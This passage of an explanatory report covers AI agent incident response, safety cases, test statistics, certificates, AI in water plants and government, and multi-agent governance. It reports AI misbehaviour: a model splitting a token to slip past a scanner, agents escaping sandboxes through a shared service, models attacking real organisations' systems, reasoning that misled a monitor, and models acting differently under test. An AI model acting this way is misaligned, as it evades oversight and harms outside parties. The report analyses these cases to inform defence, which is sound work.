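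The exclusion of prompt injection is harder to apply in practice. If a fraudster's hidden instruction had caused the twelve refunds, the refunds would not count as a control incident, because an adversary would have directed the agent. The exclusion makes sense for research on how agents behave without outside manipulation, and the older guidance already covers attacks. It also suits pre-release tests, where outsiders usually have fewer chances to plant instructions than in a public mailbox.

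But the shop can't tell at noon whether an email contained a hidden instruction. As the BeyondTrust article points out, responders seldom know why an agent acted while the incident is under way. They have its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. The shop should stop the agent and revoke its credentials in either case, then classify the incident after reading the emails. The definition also leaves some cases unclear. OpenAI's agents followed notes from other agents that had no authority over them, and it is debatable whether the agent that wrote a note was an "adversarial source".

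### NIST's planned updates

In November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop and sets out further work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's warning that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. Workshop participants also worried that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond.

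NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and is considering splitting the new material into two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the workshop, makes a similar division. Related guidance would cover incidents involving autonomous agents, training data and the AI supply chain.

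NIST also intends to study what AI systems should log, which could lead to changes in SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. A new community of interest would share lessons from incidents and could run tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident.

All this guidance is voluntary, but National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A court that used them to judge the shop would be applying advice meant mainly for developers of agents far more capable than the shop's. Part B would fit the twelve refunds better, since it would cover malfunctions in ordinary use, but NIST has not yet committed to writing it.

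## How can a deployment be shown to be safe?

After the twelve wrong refunds, the shop's owner has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to restart. Her payment company and insurer may want to know too, but they can't see inside her gateway. Assurance is the evidence and argument that would give them justified confidence that the agent is safe enough.

Testing means running the agent on chosen inputs and checking what it does. In an audit, someone compares a company's records and controls with criteria, such as whether every refund above $100 has an approval. In certification, a recognised body formally states that a company or product met a published standard when examined. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results, audit reports and certificates can be evidence in a safety case, but whoever writes the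 case has to explain why they are enough for this agent in this job.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use them to show that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. That proposal leaves out companies that, like the shop, build products on other companies' models. The shop can still write a safety case for its own deployment, but it has to rely on the developer for evidence about the model.

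### A safety case for the refund agent

The owner might start with two claims, one about money and one about personal data.

| | Money | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Wrong refunds cannot exceed $500 a day | Fewer than one reply in 1,000 discloses another customer's details |
| Argument | Every refund passes through the gateway, which applies one daily limit to all copies of the agent | The model rarely puts another customer's details in a reply |
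| Evidence | The gateway's settings; 200 test requests over the limit, all rejected; failed attempts to reach the payment company from the sandbox | 3,000 test complaints with no disclosure |
| Assumption | Nobody changes the gateway without repeating the tests | The test complaints resemble the ones the agent will receive |

The claim about money depends on software that follows fixed rules, so a few well-chosen tests are informative. The limit is still only as reliable as the code that enforces it, and the twelve wrong refunds came after a gateway update removed a different check.

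The personal-data claim depends on a model whose output varies, and the claim's assumption is the one most likely to fail. An employee would probably base the test complaints on last year's mailbox, but a fraudster will write something new. The shop could rely less on this assumption by having the gateway reject any reply that contains a postal address other than the one on the order. Part of the claim would then depend on a fixed rule, which is easier to test.

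Even if both claims are true, the deployment could still be unacceptable, because losing $500 every day would cost the shop $182,500 a year. The owner therefore also has to argue that her monitoring would let someone notice the losses within a day or two.

### How much can testing show?

As with the replayed refunds, the chance that *n* independent tests all find no disclosure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the share of replies that disclose a stranger's details. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, the shop finds the value at which that chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the bound is about 3/*n*.

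If the agent sends 300 replies a day, or 109,500 a year, the bounds look like this:

| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,095 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 110 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 11 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1 |

So 3,000 clean runs only just support the shop's claim and are compatible with about two disclosures a week. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or one in 630, and the runs would no longer support the claim. To show a rate below one in a million, the shop would need about three million clean runs. These would cost $300,000 at ten cents each, and at 300 complaints a day the shop would take 27 years to receive that many real ones.

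The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. If an employee made the 3,000 complaints by rewording 30 originals, they might provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about one in ten. Attackers deliberately break the second assumption by looking for inputs that cause failures. A failure rate of one in a million offers little protection against a fraudster who finds the email that causes the failure and sends it forty times.

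An agent can also perform well on average but still be unreliable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as succeeding consistently across repeated trials. An agent that handles 99% of complaints correctly would get through a day of 300 complaints without a mistake only about 5% of the time.

Testers also have to think of the right situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered. In one task, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an authentication token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and had its program rejoin them when it ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. OpenAI paused access, turned the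 failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be low in severity. This is useful evidence that the safeguards work on known failures, but weaker evidence that they would catch unfamiliar ones.

For the shop, a gradual launch is probably a better use of money than millions of artificial tests. The agent could handle ten complaints a day at first, while an employee checks each reply before it goes out and can stop a bad one. Real complaints are better evidence than invented ones, partly because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

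### Six runs in 141,006

Counts of real failures are scarce, which makes Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests valuable. Anthropic found that a model had broken into real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 runs where it could have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about one in 64,000 to one in 10,800.

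The six events were not independent, because four were repeats of one exercise and attacked the same company. Treating those four as one event leaves three events, or one per 47,000 runs, with an interval from roughly one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. Even this overstates how much evidence the data provide, since the other runs presumably include many repeats too.

In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The first review had relied on AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and they had missed a set of runs with internet access. The total is now seven runs, but the seventh came from outside the original group of 141,006, so dividing seven by that number would be wrong.

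Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate, although the models had behaved no better. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity to attack an outside company.

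For a safety case, the most useful rate of harm would count only runs in which the model could have caused the harm and had a reason to try. Anthropic's July report does not give the number of runs with a working internet connection. The company's later experiments suggest the rate can be very high in some circumstances. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

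None of these figures is a good estimate for the refund agent, since every incident happened in an attack exercise with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible. But ordinary use has hazards that the exercises lacked, including customers' private data and fraudsters who write to the agent. A shop also cares about smaller harms, such as a disclosed address, which would not be counted in a search for break-ins.

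The later assessment also changed the explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developer intended. It has since concluded that the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. One model's behaviour had seemed reassuring because it stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time, so a safety case that cited the original run as evidence of good judgement would have relied partly on luck.

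### Do three layers multiply?

Safety cases often rest on the claim that a harmful action would have to get past several safeguards. Suppose the shop has a model trained to refuse suspicious requests, a gateway check and a monitor. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Safeguards tend to miss the same cases. An unusually well-written false claim, for example, may deceive both the model and the monitor. If the model misses 10% of the actions it should stop, the gateway misses half of those, and the monitor misses half of the rest, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, get past all three. That is 25 times the 0.1% that would get through if each layer independently missed 10%. If all three layers missed exactly the same actions, the second and third would add nothing and 10% would get through.

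Anthropic's incidents are an example of safeguards failing together. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have caught the other incidents studied but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The same mistaken reasoning would have defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch these behaviours. This is encouraging, although developers usually build new monitors with recent incidents in mind.

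The shop can measure the overlap by planting harmful actions in a test system. If the model lets through 100 of 1,000, the shop can count how many of those 100 the gateway also misses. Testing the gateway on a fresh set of 1,000 would give only its overall miss rate, which could be 10% even if it missed half of the actions that got past the model. Layers that work in different ways should overlap less. For example, a convincing email can't change a fixed limit on money, but it might mislead a second model.

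### What do certificates cover?

Suppose the shop rents an agent from a vendor instead of running its own. The vendor's website displays badges for ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. These badges refer to quite different examinations.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a company has a working system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews | That any particular agent behaves safely |
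| SOC 2 | Whether controls on security, and optionally on privacy and other subjects, are well designed and, in a Type 2 report, worked over a period | How the agent responds to a hidden instruction or an ambiguous complaint |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for AI agents in areas such as security, safety and reliability, including tests of the agent itself | That failures are rare in the customer's own use, or that untested attacks would fail |

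ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a company can meet it and still release a bad agent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that inform its approach, which is a weaker claim than being certified under it.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report, not a certificate. It would be good evidence about, for example, who can open the vendor's log store. The vendor chooses which system the report covers, so the shop should check that it includes the refund agent. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, so it is not evidence that they worked over the following months.

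AIUC-1 comes closest to the shop's question because it is specific to agents. Its creator, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance, which could give an insurer a financial reason to want realistic tests. Even so, a few thousand successful tests can't establish a one-in-a-million failure rate, and the vendor's test system won't have the shop's returns policy or customers.

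The shop should therefore ask for the full report behind each badge, including its scope, its date and any exceptions. It can then use the report as evidence for the part of its safety case that the assessor examined, and test the rest itself.

### OpenAI's safety cases

Developers of the most capable models have only recently begun to use safety cases for their own work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models gain unexpected complexity with each new level of ability.

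According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. They recommend checking training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and using partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach. They also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them and having a live monitor that can alert staff and pause a run.

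IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

Many of these measures address what went wrong before the Hugging Face breach. Attacking every service the model can reach might have exposed the flaws in the shared package service. The automatic pause, however, would probably not have helped with the June alert, because staff did respond and decided the test could continue. The vetoes apply before a run starts, so they would not directly help an on-call employee judge an alert during the run.

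By 18 November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI expects to rely more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's behaviour, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access. Its strongest models also attack the training system repeatedly to test whether the system can contain them. These attacks provide better evidence than a fixed list of tests because the models can adapt, though they may miss a weakness that a later model finds.

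OpenAI mentions two reviewers, an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. They can see confidential evidence, but they belong to the organisation whose product they are judging. Customers cannot check a safety case that the developer keeps private.

### Reporting what happens after release

Developers already publish model cards, which describe a model and its results on pre-release tests. Hadfield and colleagues propose adding model deployment cards, which would report how the model behaves in use. A developer might publish one each quarter, with some figures public and others available only to auditors or regulators.

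One part of the card would cover how customers use and misuse the model, including successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, and how often the model cheats or misleads users. The other would cover use inside the developer, including agents' attempts to escape, signs that they are colluding, and how many employees can access the weights. Hadfield and colleagues expect the cost to be modest because developers already collect most of this data. They hope that one company's first card would put pressure on the rest.

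Deployment cards would help reveal failures too rare for tests to find, since a popular model handles far more requests than any test includes. But a company with poor monitoring would find fewer escape attempts and could look safer than a careful competitor. Anthropic's figures show how much the choice of denominator matters too. A card would be more useful if it defined each kind of incident, gave the number of runs in which that incident could have happened, and described how the company searched for it. The shop would also need figures for agents with similar tools, because other kinds of work would dominate an average across all customers.

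### Who checks the checkers?

Governments and companies have begun to commit to outside audits, but these commitments vary widely in how binding they are. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

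Illinois has instead chosen an audit law for AI developers, SB 315. Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and California's AB 1405 addresses that problem by providing for a state registry of auditors. A registry can help customers find out who carried out an audit, but it doesn't show that the audit was good. TRUSTe's privacy seals, for example, failed even though everyone knew who had issued them.

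Auditors also need shared criteria. Until formal standards exist, two auditors could examine the same company against different criteria and both pass it. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to work with developers on practices that could later inform such standards. UK AISI, a British government body that tests AI models, is not trying to impose requirements.

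An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid harsh findings, because the company can hire someone else. METR avoids part of this problem. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, donations fund the organisation, and it accepts no payment from AI companies for its work. It does accept access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. Companies could withdraw these, so METR still relies on their cooperation.

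An auditor needs access to a company's information and the right to publish enough for others to check its findings. For a report in November on the speed of AI development at Anthropic, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving its more detailed estimates. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. That concern is reasonable, but a company that decides what to remove from a report about itself has a conflict of interest. Letting a second independent reviewer read the full text and report whether the redactions changed its conclusions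 would reduce that conflict.

METR wants outside experts to do more than read transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it wants them to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. Anthropic's reversal supports the request, because its researchers discovered only by running one model again that its decision to stop was probably lucky. METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, and Anthropic has agreed that its employees may share confidential information.

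A small shop can't negotiate any of this, so it depends on what developers, vendors and auditors publish, and on tests of its own gateway. Even a thorough audit of the vendor covers only the vendor's own systems. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If customers begin to send their own agents to claim refunds, the shop's safety case will also need evidence about those exchanges.

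### When evidence goes out of date

In the shop's safety case, the 3,000 clean runs are evidence about one model with one set of instructions. If the developer replaces the model, the runs are evidence about a system the shop no longer uses. The new model may well be better, as Anthropic's newer models were in the simulated exercise, but the shop can't assume it is better at handling complaints. The 200 gateway tests remain valid when the model changes, as long as the gateway stays the same.

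The shop should therefore record which component each piece of evidence depends on, and repeat the relevant tests when that component changes. At ten cents a run, rerunning all 3,000 complaints costs $300, which is affordable for each new model but not for every small change to the instructions. A shorter set of tests could cover those small changes. If the developer allows it, the shop should also request a fixed version of the model, so that the shop can test an update before using it.

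Even without an update, fraudsters learn new methods, customers complain about new products, and an employee may connect the agent to another tool. An annual certificate could be eleven months old when one of these changes matters. The safety case therefore needs an expiry date and a list of events that reopen it, such as a new model, a new tool, a near-miss or a sudden change in the refund rate. After any of these events, the owner can reduce the agent's daily limit or return to checking every reply until she has new evidence.

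## What changes in critical infrastructure and government?

A safeguard that stops everything could do harm in critical infrastructure and government. The shop can pause its refund agent for an afternoon, but a water plant has to keep treating water and a benefits office has to keep accepting claims.

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a water plant or the heating in a hospital. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) explains why security methods used in office systems often don't suit OT. OT devices can stay in service for decades, sometimes after their makers have stopped issuing security fixes. Many predate modern identity checks and use insecure protocols, so a controller may accept commands from any machine that can reach it.

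The equipment runs almost continuously, so engineers get few chances to patch it. Even a routine security scan can knock an old device offline, and a wrong command can damage machinery, pollute a river or injure people. Before a change, specialists review its effects on safety, operations and maintenance, and engineers back up the whole system. Old devices keep few logs, which makes it harder to find out what went wrong.

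Access rules have to allow for emergencies too. An office can lock an account after several wrong passwords, but a plant operator who is locked out may be unable to stop a tank from overflowing. CISA therefore wants plants to have documented emergency access, such as short-lived accounts that auditors check closely.

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on using AI in these settings, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It has four principles:

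1. Understand the risks of AI, and train staff in them.
2. Decide whether the job needs AI at all, and protect the plant's data.
3. Set up governance, and test the system away from live equipment first.
4. Build in human oversight and a safe way to fail.

### Advising a water-plant operator

Suppose a water plant treats 10 million litres a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre, or 20 kilograms a day. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, and too much makes the water unsafe to drink. A conventional controller runs the chlorine pump. The plant adds an AI agent that reads the sensors, the weather forecast and the maintenance notes, then recommends a dose. One morning the agent misplaces a decimal point and recommends 20 milligrams per litre.

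**Read-only advice.** The plant sends its readings to an outside computer through a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. The agent works from this copy and cannot send commands back to the pump. The operator reads the recommendation, tests a water sample by hand and rejects it. CISA and its partners prefer arrangements like this, in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system gets no lasting access. They also suggest a statistical check that flags unusual recommendations, and such a check would probably have caught this one.

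The agent can now affect the pump only through the operator. If the agent has been right every day for a year, she may enter the 20 without testing a sample. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment manually.

**Approved commands.** The agent prepares the change and the operator approves it with one click. This prevents typing mistakes, but it requires a route into the plant's network that an attacker, or the agent itself, might misuse. The operator still needs an independent reading to check the agent's recommendation against. The plant should also reject any dose outside a fixed range, such as 1 to 3 milligrams, whoever approved it.

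**Direct control.** If the agent sets the pump itself, about 69,000 litres of water will receive ten times the intended dose in the first ten minutes. Freezing the agent's process, as the shop did with copies 27 and 31, wouldn't help, because the pump would keep running at its last setting. The plant needs a shutdown procedure that returns the pump to the conventional controller at a known safe dose.

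| Arrangement | Route into the plant's network | What can stop the wrong dose | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only advice | None | The operator's own test | She trusts the advice and enters the dose herself |
| Approved commands | Carries changes she has approved | Her approval, and fixed limits | She approves without checking, or someone else uses the route |
| Direct control | Always open to the agent | Fixed limits, and a separate safety system | The agent chooses a harmful dose within the limits, or loses its connection to the model |

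The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because AI systems may respond too slowly for the equipment. They also say that large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind most agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

Some kinds of AI can still be used near machinery. Some controllers already run small, pre-trained models that detect faults or help keep equipment in a safe state. Engineers can test such a model across its full, narrow range of outputs, whereas an LLM can respond differently to the same readings. The second principle may be the strongest argument against direct control here. The plant already has a controller that adjusts chlorine reliably, so giving the job to an agent would add risk for little benefit. The agent is more useful for work the controller can't do, such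 as noticing from the maintenance notes that a sensor is due for replacement.

### Can the plant keep its old controller?

Replacing every old device could take years and require shutdowns the plant's operators can't accept. A compensating control is a measure elsewhere in the system that makes up for a protection the equipment lacks.

Suppose the chlorine controller is 25 years old and accepts commands from any machine on its network. The plant can move it to its own small network and allow commands only from a jump host, a guarded computer that engineers must sign in to first. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* lists jump hosts with multifactor authentication among the main recommendations of CISA's April guide, along with passive monitoring, which listens to traffic without sending the controller anything it might fail to handle.

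These measures can stand in for missing passwords and logs as long as every command passes through them. They don't stop a wrong command that arrives by the approved route, so if the agent has valid access to the jump host, its command for a 20-milligram dose will still go through. A filter in front of the controller could block that command, but only if it can interpret the controller's protocol, and some of these protocols are proprietary. If the filter can't interpret the protocol, the plant should keep the agent read-only until it can replace the controller.

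Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. CISA warns that people can bridge separated networks, for example with a USB stick, and advises against buying equipment that relies on isolation alone. OpenAI's agents escaped from separate sandboxes through a shared service, and a plant may have a similar connection that everyone has forgotten. CISA recommends moving gradually, with each purchase, to devices that have their own logging, secure communication and identity checks.

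### Careful adoption

In May 2026, agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published broader guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, co-wrote it. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five classes and illustrates each with an invented scenario. The table matches each scenario with one of the agencies' recommendations.

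| Risk class | Scenario | A relevant recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses and approves payments. | Issue temporary credentials for high-impact actions |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on permissions that it checked only at start-up. An attacker uses them to reach the agents for billing and refunds. | Check authorisation at every request |
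| Behaviour | Someone outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". It deletes them. | Hold requests to delete logs until a person approves |
| Structural | Agents keep passing one another vague tasks, overload the system and accept one another's false outputs. | Limit the resources agents can use, and interrupt long-running tasks |
| Accountability | Several agents help to approve a payment, and nobody can tell which one caused the mistake. | Keep one audit log of all exchanges between agents |

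The agencies make more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. They group the recommendations by stage, from design to operation, so a small utility has to work out which matter most, but an appendix lists the basic security measures to put in place before using agents.

Overall, the agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should start with clearly defined tasks and extend an agent's access gradually as evidence accumulates. Until security practices and standards mature, they should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed at all, since eliminating it may be safer than automating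 it.

At the water plant, an agent could draft next month's maintenance rota, because a supervisor can correct a bad draft before anyone takes a pump apart. It shouldn't set the chlorine dose, because nobody can undo a wrong dose once people have drunk the water. Drafting the rota would become riskier if the plant later let the agent shut down pumps according to the rota it had written. The agencies anticipate this and want controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself.

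This advice is in some tension with current practice. The same guidance says at the start that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, which is hard to describe as low-risk. Organisations already using agents for such work may find the advice on reversibility more useful, because they can apply it to one action at a time.

### Does a person have to approve every step?

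US officials disagreed at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 about whether AI systems always need a human in the loop. According to MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said they do. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after staff cuts and with limited contract support. He would let AI tools do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously.

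A rough calculation supports Rojas on the practical point. If an agency's agents take 20,000 steps a day and a person spends 20 seconds checking each one, the checking takes 111 hours, or the full working day of about 14 people. Twenty seconds is also too short to check anything complicated. If only one step in a hundred needs approval, checking at the same speed takes just over an hour, and the agency could spend several minutes on each step instead.

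But a shortage of staff doesn't make an unsupervised action safer. Rojas's arrangement would suit an agent that summarises reports, because an employee can correct a bad summary later. It would fail at the water plant if the agent controlled the pump and reported the wrong dose afterwards. If an agency can't spare anyone to approve an irreversible action, it shouldn't let the agent take that action.

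The two positions may be closer than they sound. Phogat didn't necessarily mean that a person must approve each step, and Rojas said he would not give an agent his own privileges. The May guidance offers a middle course, in which people approve high-impact actions and those that are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security vendor, told the same conference that the employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". The switch would help only if someone were watching the agent closely enough to use it in time.

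### Do organisations follow the guidance?

The guidance has reached operators, but it is harder to show that they follow it. WaterISAC shared the December document with water utilities the day after it appeared, in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) told hospitals that the guidance could inform their use of AI in energy control, heating and life-safety systems. Neither notice shows that any plant or hospital changed its practice.

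The officials in Washington gave some evidence about practice, though they were describing their own agencies at a public event. Rojas said the Department of Agriculture uses staff training, multifactor authentication, vetting of AI tools and continuous network monitoring. These measures match the guidance, but he credited the department's zero-trust work, so the department might have adopted them without the newer documents. The survey of government security leaders described earlier found little consistent enforcement.

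Both joint documents are voluntary, although Mayer Brown predicts that the May guidance will influence what regulators expect. A count of AI systems that can send commands into OT networks would be better evidence of adoption, as would inspections that test whether staff can still run a plant when its AI is switched off.

### When the agents are outside

Government also has to deal with AI tools it doesn't control, such as those that benefits claimants use. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies what happens when AI makes it easy to write requests to government. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service.

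The search covered 13 areas of government in 12 countries. AI models searched the web and drafted a record of each possible case, and a person reviewed the results. Each included case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source who attributed the change to AI. From 2,288 candidate services, the search produced 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials made the attribution in 58 of them.

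Some German social courts largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits. But most of the cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith.

In 87% of cases, AI wrote the text and people usually handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues count a chatbot with web search as an agent, so most of what they found is flooding by people with chatbots. They found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites by themselves, but officials can recognise AI-written text more easily than a form an agent has filled in.

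The study can't establish how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many sources to have independently made the same mistake. But the sources may not be independent, which weakens the argument. An office with a backlog has a reason to blame AI, and officials read the same news stories about it.

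Even a moderate surge can overwhelm a service that runs close to its capacity. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 claims a month and receives 950. If claims rise by 55%, as they did in the German courts, it receives about 1,470, and its backlog grows by about 470 a month. After a year, the backlog would take more than five months to clear even if no new claims arrived.

Most of these claimants have a right to apply, so a government can't simply block them as the shop can block a fraudster who sends forty false claims. Schmitz and colleagues expect fees, caps on requests and in-person appointments to stop most flooding, as they did in earlier surges. Governments can introduce such measures quickly, and had done so in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation.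 But fees and appointments most deter poorer and less confident people, who often gain the most from AI's help with a complicated form.

A cap on the number of requests wouldn't stop someone from sending a 4,000-page letter. A form with short, fixed fields would limit the length of a claim without anyone having to judge whether it is valid. In 21 cases, governments introduced their own AI tools, such as software that detects fake medical certificates. These tools need the same limits as any other agent or model that reads text from strangers, because a claim can contain a prompt injection.

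Schmitz and colleagues think the risk is highest for services that offer large benefits but have been hard to use, such as courts and tax refunds, where paperwork used to limit demand. They recommend that governments identify their most exposed services now, clarify which responses are legal, and connect those services to digital identity systems. A verified identity would let an office limit each person to a reasonable number of claims, however many agents that person uses. More than 100 jurisdictions already have some digital identity infrastructure, but its maturity varies widely. Larger redesigns of public services can take years or decades.

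## Who should build and require shared infrastructure?

The shop can record everything its own refund agent does and check each refund at the gateway, but it can't do the same for the courier's agent. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle never arrived. The refund agent asks the courier's agent about the parcel, receives the answer "delivered" and refuses the refund. The courier had left the parcel at a pick-up point ten miles from her home, which counts as delivery in the courier's system but not under the shop's returns policy. Both agents followed their instructions, and neither company's log shows a fault.

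In an Australian government-funded report on multi-agent systems, Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance the agents share. One company may govern every agent, as the shop does when its refund agent consults its fraud checker. Several companies may deploy agents under agreed rules, as the shop and the courier could. Agents may also meet on the open internet with no agreed rules, as when a stranger's shopping agent emails the shop. The less governance the agents share, the fewer useful controls a company can apply alone.

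### What has to cross the boundary

To settle the dispute over the kettle, the two companies have to combine their records and agree on what the records mean. The table shows how some of the controls that Reid and colleagues describe would apply to this case.

| What the companies share | What it would settle | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of key terms | Whether "delivered" includes a pick-up point | Both companies, in their contract |
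| Agent identities tied to a responsible company | Whether the answer came from the courier's own agent | An identity service that both accept |
| Signed records | What the shop asked and what the courier answered | Each company, for its own systems |
| A tamper-evident log | Whether anyone changed a record afterwards | A log operator that both trust |
| A dispute process | Who pays for the kettle | Both companies, or a platform that sets the terms |

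The courier's signature prevents it from telling a different story later, but as with any signed log, the account may still be wrong.

Some responsibilities also have to extend beyond the company deploying the agent. In one of the report's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again. But once the supplier has accepted, the company can't cancel the deal alone unless the supplier or the marketplace agreed beforehand to a cooling-off period.

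Much of this analysis anticipates problems that are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, even internally. Payments are further along. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, which lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank see that an agent made the purchase.

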